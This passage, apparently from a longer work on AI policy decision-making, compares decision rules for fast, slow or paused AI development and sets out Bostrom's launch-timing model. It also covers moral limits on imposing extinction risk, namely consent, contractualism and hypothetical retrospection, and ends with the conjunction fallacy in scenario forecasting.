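The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst score is 0 for both fast and slow development and 35 for the moratorium, so the rule favours the moratorium. Applying the rule requires a ranking of the outcomes, but no probabilities or exact scores.

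The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that nobody could accept. The choice about advanced AI clearly meets the third condition and arguably the first. The second is doubtful, because someone with a fatal illness that advanced AI might cure would care a great deal about the difference between 35 and 80.

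Outside such situations, maximin leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who must choose between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so someone following maximin would stay in New York, however small the risk.

The rule's result also depends heavily on which disasters the assessor has thought of. The moratorium looks safe in the table because nobody has written down how it could go wrong. If the table had a fifth state in which enforcing the ban leads to a worldwide dictatorship, where the moratorium scores −10 and the other options score 0 or more, an assessor using maximin would have to reject the moratorium, even if that state were extremely unlikely.

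### The smallest regret

Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as disasters. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score available in that scenario. The assessor finds each option's largest regret and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Easy, sound | Easy, power concentrates | Hard, delay helps | Hard, delay does not help | Largest regret |
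|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 0 | 15 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| **Slow** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 35 | **35** |
| **Moratorium** | 65 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 65 |

Slow development comes out best because it is never very far from the best choice in any scenario. The moratorium, which maximin favours, does worst because it gives up 65 points if safe AI turns out to be easy and institutions are sound. Many people find this way of comparing options closer to how they would judge a decision afterwards. A government would be open to blame for banning a safe technology as well as for rushing a dangerous one.

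The rule has an odd defect, though, because adding an option that cannot win can change the ranking of the others. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth option that scores 70 if delay does not help and 0 in every other state. Its largest regret is 100, so it cannot win. But it raises the best score in the last column from 35 to 70, which raises the largest regret of slow development to 70. The moratorium's largest regret stays at 65, so the moratorium now wins. Anyone who draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

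Like maximin, minimax regret ignores how likely each state is. In the original table, the 35 points that slow development loses in the last state count the same whether that state's probability is 1% or 70%.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for long-term problems such as water supply and climate policy. The analyst tests a proposed option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and looks for what the cases where it fails have in common. They then revise the option to address those failures and test it again. The aim is to find an option that does acceptably well under most plausible assumptions, even if it is rarely the best.

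"Acceptably well" requires a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine the result. With a threshold score of 50, slow development passes in three states, fast development in one and the moratorium in none. With a threshold of 30, the moratorium passes in all four. Counting the states in which an option passes also treats the states as equally important, which is close to implicitly giving them equal probabilities.

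The procedure is most useful for improving the options. Slow development fails only in the fourth state, so the assessor might add a rule that halts all further development if inspectors cannot establish that a system is safe. Suppose the extra checks lower the score by 5 points in each of the first three states, and the halt leads to a late moratorium in the fourth, which scores 30. The scores are then 75, 50, 55 and 30. With the middle weights, the new option's expected value is 59, slightly below that of plain slow development. With the pessimist's weights it is 39, higher than the moratorium's. Its largest regret is 25, the lowest of any option.

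This depends on the halt working. If inspectors miss the danger half the time, or the government gives in to the companies half the time, the fourth state is worth 15 on average and the pessimist's total drops to 28.5. The halt has to succeed about 81% of the time before a pessimist should prefer it to a moratorium. People who disagree about whether it would succeed that often can at least investigate the question, for example by checking how good the inspectors' tests are.

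### How far the numbers can move

In a break-even analysis, the assessor works out how much a number would have to change to alter the verdict. This is often more informative than the totals, especially when the numbers are guesses.

The catastrophe scores of 0 are the first to check, because 0 may be far too high for extinction. With the middle weights, fast development has a 30% chance of catastrophe, and its total falls below the moratorium's if catastrophe scores less than about −57. Slow development has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and its total falls below the moratorium's if catastrophe scores less than −255. At −255, the drop from a moratorium to a catastrophe is about four and a half times as large as the rise from a moratorium to the best outcome in the table. Someone who counts only people now alive might think that score too low, while someone who counts all the generations that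 extinction would prevent would probably think it too high.

The probabilities have break-even points too. If the first three states keep their proportions, the probability of the fourth has to reach about 48% before the moratorium beats slow development. The choice between fast and slow development depends mostly on the third state, and not on the fourth, where both score 0. With the fourth state held at 10%, slow development beats fast development as long as the chance that safety is hard but delay helps is above about 7%. So a supporter of slow development only needs to show that this chance is not very small, not that AI is probably dangerous.

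Changing one number at a time can give false reassurance. Slow development still ranks first if only the catastrophe score changes, to −100 (a total of 50.5), or if only the probability of the fourth state changes, to 25% (a total of 50.4). If both changes are right, its total is about 25 and the moratorium ranks first.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies this kind of analysis to a real choice. He measures value by the life expectancy of people now alive and begins with two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

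Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (here 1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

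Discounting lowers it as well. A discount rate of 3% makes a year of life count about 3% less for every year that someone has to wait for it. A life expectancy of 40 years then counts as about 18, and one of 1,400 as about 33. These are the break-even risks that follow from Bostrom's formulas:

| Assumptions about a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| **1,400 years of life** | 97% |
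| **60 years of life** | 33% |
| **60 years, each twice as good** | 67% |
| **1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year** | 44% |
| **1,400 years, discounted at 3%, each twice as good** | 72% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing years of life after age 1,200 as highly as the next few years. But even the lowest figure in the table is far above the risk of extinction that most people would call tolerable, so the conclusion that a large risk can raise life expectancy does not depend on that assumption alone.

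According to a footnote in the paper, x could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. The formula would then give the same answer for a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone as for one that was certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Life expectancy is an average, so it is the same in both cases, even though humanity probably ends in the first and survives in the second.

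### How long to wait

Comparing only launching advanced AI now with never launching it leaves out the most popular option, launching it later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk each year, but about 2.5% of the people now alive die during each year of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year multiplied by the chance that the launch would succeed.

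Take a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. It also costs 2.5% of people their 80% chance of a very long life, which comes to 2 points as well. The two almost cancel, and the exact answer is a wait of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year removes 5 points and costs only 1.25, so waiting pays for 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to about 19%. The formula for the best waiting time is

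t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Some of the results, without discounting, are:

| Annual fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
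| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless unless the initial risk is high. In the top row, the model's optimal choice is to launch as soon as the risk is below about 69%, because at that rate of progress too many people would die while waiting for the risk to fall further.

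Other assumptions can move a result by decades. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding moderate risk aversion makes the best wait 4.4 years. None of these assumptions is extreme, and Bostrom considers them all worth modelling.

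He then drops the assumption that safety research makes steady progress. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with their work. In his illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause between building the system and launching it ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight variants.

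If the decision-maker can also hurry the first stage, the best plan in the model is often to do so. In one variant, where AGI is ten years away and the initial risk is again 20%, the best plan is to launch 8.7 years earlier than would otherwise happen. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of safety progress once the system is finished. He gives reasons to expect one, but the rates are his own illustrations, and if safety research were no faster with the finished system, hurrying towards it would gain much less. The advice also depends on someone being free to pause. He notes that any lead the front-runner has today is a matter of months, so a competitor could catch up during a pause.

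In his last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and tests provide evidence. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than set a launch date in advance. This resembles licensing with a halt and shares its weakness, since the tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

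### What the model leaves out

The timing model treats the launch date as a dial that someone can turn. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control, and he lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Work moves to secret projects, to the military or to less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends.
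- A temporary pause becomes permanent, or enforcing it requires a dangerously powerful state.

He also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research, but far fewer. An assessor would need a similar list for hurrying, which could provoke a race or concentrate power in one company. The lists don't give the likelihood of each effect, but they help to fill in the moratorium's row of a decision table, where a constant 35 is clearly too simple.

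Besides the interests of future generations, the paper sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, among them AI systems with moral status.

He does examine distribution among existing people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best waiting time. The view that living much beyond 70 adds little to a life lengthens it, because success is then worth less and the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He rejects this view because it probably reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might remove.

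### Objections to the baseline

The model compares a normal lifespan, a very long one and death. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper pointed out that a badly managed launch could also lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If the average failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, it would score −1,400 years in the formula instead of 0, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another reader thought such fates belonged among the arcane considerations, but a third replied that they happen every day.

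Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the paper considers this but objects that Bostrom never estimates its probability. In one part of the paper, Bostrom supposes that death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, and finds that the best pauses become longer. He also writes that if people expected a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years. But the main tables leave out such medical progress, and DaystarEld thinks this amounts to assuming that its probability is near zero.

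The omission could substantially change the break-even risk. If there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years, and the break-even risk falls to about 78%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk falls to about 49%.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper, apparently Bostrom himself, agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower pace. But he says progress has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be a reason to pause as late as possible. He also mentions the risk that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order kills many people during the wait. If people were safe both individually and collectively, he concludes, a much slower and more cautious approach would be better even under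 a model that counts only existing people. So the disagreement is mainly about how likely medical progress is, and neither side gives a figure.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Several readers of Bostrom's paper thought that its moral starting point determined its conclusion. One objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The same reader complained that the paper sometimes omits its qualifications, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without specifying the moral view on which this holds.

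Bostrom answered that he does not think the view is correct all things considered. He said it may be one component of a more plausible position, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament, and he thinks it useful to study the components one at a time. He also argued that the view is closer to actual policy than its critics suggest, because governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. When critics objected that people also care about their children, he replied that they care about their parents too, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

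The first answer is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but an assessor cannot use the recommended dates until someone has done the same calculation for the other components. For a rough version, suppose that only humanity's survival matters, and that other dangers carry an invented 0.1% risk of extinction a year until superintelligence removes them. Each year of waiting then means a loss of 0.1% instead of 2.5%. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months.

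The result is also sensitive to a much smaller concession. One of the readers recalculated Bostrom's table assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, their life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By the model's formula, the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every case in the recalculated table involves a delay before launch. Large delays reduce existing people's life expectancy only moderately, so the precise launch date matters less to them than the model's exact-looking waiting times suggest.

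### Growth against extinction

AI may also make people richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2024) models this benefit with a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Bostrom notes in his summary of earlier work that the best number of years depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility.

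For example, suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, and life at today's level of consumption scores 6. In both of the following cases, the first 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01 to that score.

In the first case, each 1% increase in consumption adds 0.01 to the score, no matter how rich people already are. Running the AI for a year therefore adds about 0.1, but the 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected score by 1%. At a score of 6, that loss is only 0.06, so the planner keeps running the AI until the score reaches 10, where the gain and the loss are equal. This takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the planner has accepted a total extinction risk of about 33%.

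In the second case, extra consumption loses its value faster, and the score is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The score is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of just over 4%. No amount of wealth could justify a risk above one in seven, because even a six-in-seven chance of a score just below 7 is worth less on average than a certain 6. The growth rate, the annual risk and the value of life today are the same in both cases, so the difference between 33% and 4% comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

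The tolerable risk is much larger if AI also reduces death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. A rich person may gain little from a second house but a great deal from not dying. This helps explain why higher risks are tolerable in Bostrom's model, which is about lifespan, than in a model of wealth alone.

His model also has a curve, and it is gentle. Health economists have estimated how people value additional years of life, and he extends their results to much longer lives. On his middle estimate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Without discounting, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%. But people's choices about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how they would value living for centuries, which nobody has experienced.

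One way to check whether the estimate fits a particular person is to ask whether they would accept a coin flip between dying now and living for 1,400 years. If they would refuse, they value the long life at less than twice their present one, and their break-even risk is below 50%. Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, though researchers could run one. If he is right, the gentle curve overstates the risk that most existing people would accept for themselves.

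## Moral limits that a weighted sum leaves out

A weighted sum doesn't distinguish between whether people would accept a risk for themselves and whether anyone else may impose it on them. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, describes how standard risk-benefit analysis adds up everyone's risks and benefits, and approves a project if the benefits are larger, no matter who gets them. By that calculation, a man who risks his neighbour's life to make himself rich has done nothing worse than a man who risks his own.

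After ranking the options by their totals, an assessor still has to check whether the highest-scoring option puts other people's lives at greater risk than anyone may impose, whether those people have agreed to the risk, and whether whoever made the choice could still defend it if it went badly.

### A ceiling on risk

The simplest limit is a probability of catastrophe that no benefit can justify exceeding. Passengers who refuse to let Häggström's taxi driver jump the opening bridge probably have such a limit, since few of them would ask how much the five minutes saved are worth. Häggström lists three differences between the driver and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model, and thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman. In Altman's case nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't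 ask the people he puts at risk. Greater stakes call for more restraint only if the possible harm grows more than the possible benefit, and Bostrom disputes that it does.

Häggström's example of a ceiling is Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2%. Aaronson defines the parameter more narrowly than Häggström does. In *Should GPT exist?*, he asks what probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02". This figure counts only the benefit of knowledge, so someone who also hoped for cures might accept a higher risk.

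Many readers mistook Aaronson's 2% ceiling on acceptable risk for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrects them, but also estimates a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He puts the chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity at least as high. Because the ceiling is a moral judgement and the estimate is a prediction, someone can share Aaronson's ceiling and still reject his conclusion that research should proceed, with extreme caution. One reader did, because he thought no reasonable estimate of the danger could be below about 30%.

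A ceiling on risk has to apply to a whole course of action. In the earlier example, each of the 35 releases respects a 2% ceiling, but if the risks are independent, humanity has only a 49% chance of surviving them all. Keeping the total risk to 2% would then mean limiting each release to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The total could be lower if the risks are not independent. For example, if the only danger is a 2% chance that today's training methods have a fatal flaw that would appear at the first release, the next 34 releases add no risk. But a developer who does not know which case is true cannot assume the one with the lower total risk.

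The same arithmetic applies across companies. Five developers who each keep their own total risk to 2% together impose a risk of up to 9.6%, so the ceiling has to be applied by someone who can add up the risk from all of them, such as a government or an international body.

In the invented decision table, fast development has a 30% chance of catastrophe under the middle probabilities, and slow development has a 10% chance. A 2% ceiling on the chance of catastrophe rules out both. That leaves the moratorium, which has an expected value of 35, compared with 60.5 for slow development. The assessor should report that the limit lowers the expected value by 25.5 points.

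That tradeoff assumes that a moratorium is safe. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. If he is right, every option exceeds the ceiling, including doing nothing. The ceiling then has to apply to the risk an option creates, which can be measured as the net change in risk or as the risk the option itself causes. The earlier project, which has a 5% chance of killing everyone but cuts other dangers from 8% to 1%, passes on the first measure and fails on the second. Which measure to use depends on whether causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one.

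Häggström argues that developers should have to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. Without such a rule, a ceiling on risk restrains only those developers who happen to be worried. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, and the test went ahead, but a report that three of them wrote on the question, dated 1946, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in GPT-4, which OpenAI released although its 2023 report on the model called it "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and recommended further research.

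### Consent to a risk that nobody can escape

Whether the taxi driver's passengers agree to the risk matters as much as the odds. If they had all been thrill-seekers and said yes, the driver would have wronged nobody in the car. Informed consent works this way in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient, even one who isn't an expert, can veto some treatments.

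Häggström cites Hansson's dilemma about extending informed consent to large projects. If every affected person has a veto, one refusal blocks the project, and hardly any railway or power station would ever have been built. If people do not have a veto, some bear a risk they did not agree to, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. He also objects that the procedure presents people with a finished proposal, when they might have wanted a say in what the alternatives were.

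In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong examines what else "consent" could mean for a technology that affects everyone. As with advanced AI, nobody can opt out of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and people not yet born will live with the results. Wong distinguishes three models of consent.

Explicit consent is the kind used in medicine. Asking billions of people for it would be hard in practice, future generations cannot give it, and it is unclear how anyone could give *informed* consent to something that experts themselves do not understand.

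Relying on implied consent means inferring agreement from what people have accepted elsewhere. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not accepted a risk of extinction, least of all on behalf of neighbours who never used it. The hundred million people who had signed up to use ChatGPT by early 2023 therefore did not approve that risk by signing up, though a developer might assume they did. Wong adds that the implied consent model requires an objective way to compare risks and leaves the decision to the experts who compare them.

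Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under fair conditions. It is the easiest form of consent to apply because it doesn't require asking anyone, but it isn't actual consent. If good reasons show that people would agree, those reasons seem to provide the whole justification, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to it.

Wong argues that the choice among them depends on what one thinks democracy is, and he does not make that choice himself. Those who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will insist on explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may accept something weaker. One proposal he discusses is that a decision is legitimate if the institutions making it are legitimate, represent everyone it affects, and respect their rights.

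Häggström's own proposal is close to this. He asks for collective democratic consent, given through elections in which campaigns centre on the risks of AI and voters are well informed about them. Writing in 2025, he saw none of this. He thinks such consent would be needed even if extinction were out of the question, because successful AI development would also upend the labour market and most of society. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) complains more bluntly that all eight billion people risk annihilation because a few thousand developers in Northern California will not restrain themselves.

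Aaronson answers that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or the internet either, and he asks by what right anyone would now take AI away. The comparison is fair for AI's upheaval of people's working lives. It is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to regulate AI afterwards, whereas societies could regulate cars after the first accidents.

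Collective consent also has gaps. An American election cannot give consent for people in Nigeria, who would die in the same catastrophe. A majority can vote to endanger a minority, but the vote does not cancel anyone's rights. The consent requirement applies to every option, including a moratorium. A moratorium would burden sick people who have not agreed to it, just as healthy people have not agreed to a race. For each option, an assessor can usefully record who bears the risk, who has had a say, and who has had neither a say nor a share of the benefit.

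### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, can be applied when nobody has asked the people affected. It requires an action to be justifiable to each of them individually, so small gains to many people do not automatically outweigh a large loss to one. If the action carries risks, whether it is justifiable can depend on when the justification is given. Steuwer describes the usual debate as one between *ex ante* contractualism, which bases the justification on each person's prospects before the event, and *ex post* contractualism, which bases it on the outcomes.

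Suppose a launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise adds 20 years to every life. An 85-year-old who expected five more years can now expect 0.7 × 25 = 17.5. A ten-year-old who expected 75 can now expect 0.7 × 95 = 66.5. The old person gains 12.5 years and the child loses 8.5. They gain two years each on average, so a sum of expected life-years favours the launch. Under *ex ante* contractualism, the child still has a complaint, because the launch shortens the life she can expect.

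At a risk of 10%, both of them gain, so the *ex ante* complaint disappears, but the *ex post* complaint remains. If the catastrophe happens, the child loses 75 years, whereas nobody loses more than 20 extra years if the launch never takes place. In its plain form, this reasoning would forbid the launch even at a risk of one in a million. It would also forbid driving, since some pedestrian will certainly die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation, because on that view they have no complaint if their prospects were good beforehand. Steuwer thinks the choice between the two views is badly framed and proposes a third.

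An assessor doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this. If an option fails for some people even *ex ante*, as the 30% launch does, neither view supports it. If compensation is part of what makes ordinary risks acceptable, extinction is a special case on any view, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

Hansson's own test is close to the *ex ante* one. He holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that stands unless something weightier overrides it. In daily life, the exchange of risks overrides it. A pedestrian accepts the danger from other people's cars and in return may drive, or use a wood stove that pollutes other people's air. He considers an imposed risk acceptable if it is part of a system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Hansson rejects the more familiar standard, under which a risk is acceptable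 if most people would take it themselves, because it disregards anyone more cautious than average.

On this test, whether the risk is permissible depends partly on who benefits. A subsistence farmer and a shareholder in an AI company face the same chance of extinction. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, the farmer gets little or nothing in exchange for bearing that risk.

### Hypothetical retrospection

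Hansson noticed something odd about accidents. Before one, a company may defend its safety measures by showing that more would have cost more than they were worth. After it, the company hardly ever says that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial overall. It admits that it should have done more, or blames someone else. A justification that people drop as soon as the worst happens was perhaps never a good one, and his method is a way of finding this out in advance:

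1. For each option, imagine several ways in which events could unfold after someone has chosen it. Look especially for those in which the choice would be hardest to defend.
2. Pick a moment in each of these futures from which to look back. When comparing options, use moments at which the same things are known. A lottery ticket and a cash gift need comparing after the draw.
3. From there, judge the decision by today's moral values and by what the chooser could have known at the time, taking into account how events unfolded as well as how they ended.
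4. Choose an option that is morally acceptable from every one of these viewpoints. If there is none, choose the option whose worst failure is the least serious.

The third step distinguishes the method from simply avoiding regret. Someone who declines to put their savings into a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, and still have been right. The person looking back can also appeal to futures that did not happen. In Hansson's example, a factory owner buys a fire alarm that never goes off, but the purchase was still right because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he may still be able to defend his choice, given how unlikely a fire was and what else he needed the money for.

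Probabilities are therefore relevant to the assessment but don't settle it. Hansson accepts counting expected deaths when deciding whether to make seat belts compulsory, because with hundreds of road deaths a year the average is a reliable guide to what will happen. He does not accept the same reasoning for a unique event.

### Fast development, seen from two futures

Take a government that chooses fast development now, and look back from 2045.

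In the good future, AI systems are safe, medicine has advanced enormously, and most people share in the gains. Under step three, this outcome does not justify the government's decision. A taxi driver who jumps the gap and lands safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives. The government needs reasons that were good at the time, for example that it knew how many people were dying of diseases AI might cure, that independent inspectors had tested the systems, and that it was ready to stop. If it skipped the inspections to save three months, the decision was wrong, even though it happened to turn out well.

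In the catastrophic future, nobody may be left to look back on the decision. Hansson allows for this by having an imaginary judge with the chooser's own moral standards evaluate it instead. The judge would probably reject the defence that the catastrophe was unlikely and the expected benefits were large, knowing that half the researchers in the latest large survey had put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, that slower options had been available, and that nobody had asked the people who died.

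Hansson holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of permissible choices. This argument, which developers could use to claim more freedom because nobody knows the risk from AI, may not apply to them as it does to a doctor. A doctor with reliable evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70% must prescribe the better one, but has more freedom if the figures are doubtful. The doctor is choosing between treatments for the patient's own good, however, and cannot find out more before prescribing. Developers expose third parties to risk, and more testing could reduce much of their ignorance.

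The other options need the same treatment. Suppose an assessor rates how indefensible each would be, from 0 (acceptable) to 10, with these invented results:

| | Safe AI turns out to be easy | Safe AI turns out to be hard | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| **Slow development under licence** | 2 | 5 | **5** |
| **Moratorium** | 6 | 1 | 6 |

No option is acceptable from every viewpoint, so this is what Hansson calls a moral dilemma, and his rule selects slow development. The table looks like the one for minimax regret, but there fast development would have zero regret if safe AI were easy. Here it is rated 4, because the gamble was wrong even though it turned out well. The ratings also depend on what people knew. With solid evidence that the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion, the rating of 9 would fall to almost zero.

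The ratings are the method's weak point, because Hansson offers no scale that would stop people from rating scenarios to fit their existing views. Someone who already dislikes AI companies will find the catastrophic future indefensible and the moratorium's failures forgivable. Hansson concedes that nobody had tested whether the method helps people agree. He hopes it does because, after real accidents, people tend to argue about who should have acted and rarely about what they should have done.

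### People who die while others wait

Holding back also leaves people to die. This is a serious objection to every limit discussed so far, and the moratorium's 6 reflects it. At the present rate, about 620 million people will die in the next ten years. If safe AI turns out to be easy, some of them will have died of diseases it could have cured, and a minister who held it back would have to face their families. On Bostrom's figures, for people now alive, a launch would be worth a risk of up to 97%.

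Aaronson gives the example of the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They believed they were saving the world, but in his view they made electricity more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped to cause today's climate crisis. One of his readers replied that many of them expected oil to run out soon anyway and could not have foreseen the result. Hypothetical retrospection allows that defence, but people who slow AI down today cannot use it, because they have heard the objection.

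On the traditional view, doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, although letting the five die is a larger loss. Hansson's principle that nobody may inflict a loss on one person to benefit another is similar. A developer whose system kills people has harmed them, while one who holds the system back has only failed to save others from disease.

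The distinction between causing and allowing deaths can decide a close case. Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk of killing all eight billion people from 10% to 5%, which prevents 400 million expected deaths, but lets 450 million people die whom faster development would have saved. Faster development is better if all deaths count equally, but if causing a death is a fifth worse than allowing one, the 400 million count as 480 million and the delay is better.

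But the distinction can't justify Aaronson's 2% ceiling if it only gives extra weight to the years lost. On Bostrom's assumptions, people have 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain. To bring his break-even risk down from 97% to 2%, each year of life that a launch took away would have to count about 1,700 times as much as each year it added, which hardly anyone believes. A defender of the ceiling has to say either that people have a right not to be gambled with, which benefits to others cannot override, or that the extra centuries are not worth so much.

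It also matters who decides against building a system. A company that chooses not to build it merely allows deaths that the system might have prevented. A government that forbids everyone to build it is intervening, which is closer to stopping an ambulance than to failing to call one. The government therefore can't defend the ban by saying that it merely allowed the deaths. It has to argue that the system would have endangered people, like an ambulance about to drive through a crowd, so its case again depends on how likely and how avoidable the danger is.

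Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient leaves out the other people put at risk. The patient's operation endangers only his own life, and he can consent to it. Launching superintelligence would also endanger healthy children, and his consent does not cover them. He may still have a strong claim to their help. A government that slows AI down to protect the children owes him something in return, such as money for medical AI too limited to threaten anyone and a fixed date on which it must justify the delay again.

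## How scenarios mislead their users, and how to check an assessment

An assessor who has compared the options and checked the leading one against moral limits still has to look for errors. Arithmetic mistakes are fairly easy to find. It is much harder to notice that a well-told scenario has changed how likely one thinks an outcome is, so it helps to know how this happens.

### Details that make an outcome seem likelier

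In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. But an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more probable than a suspension, because every future with both is also a future with a suspension.

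Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In the same research, 245 students made it when estimating the probability of a natural disaster. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

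People make the error more often when one detail seems to explain another. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% said "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" was more probable than "he has had a heart attack". When the age described a different man, 29% made the equivalent mistake. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Of the students who read about a shady businessman under investigation, 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50% among students whose version added that the killing was to stop the employee talking to the police.

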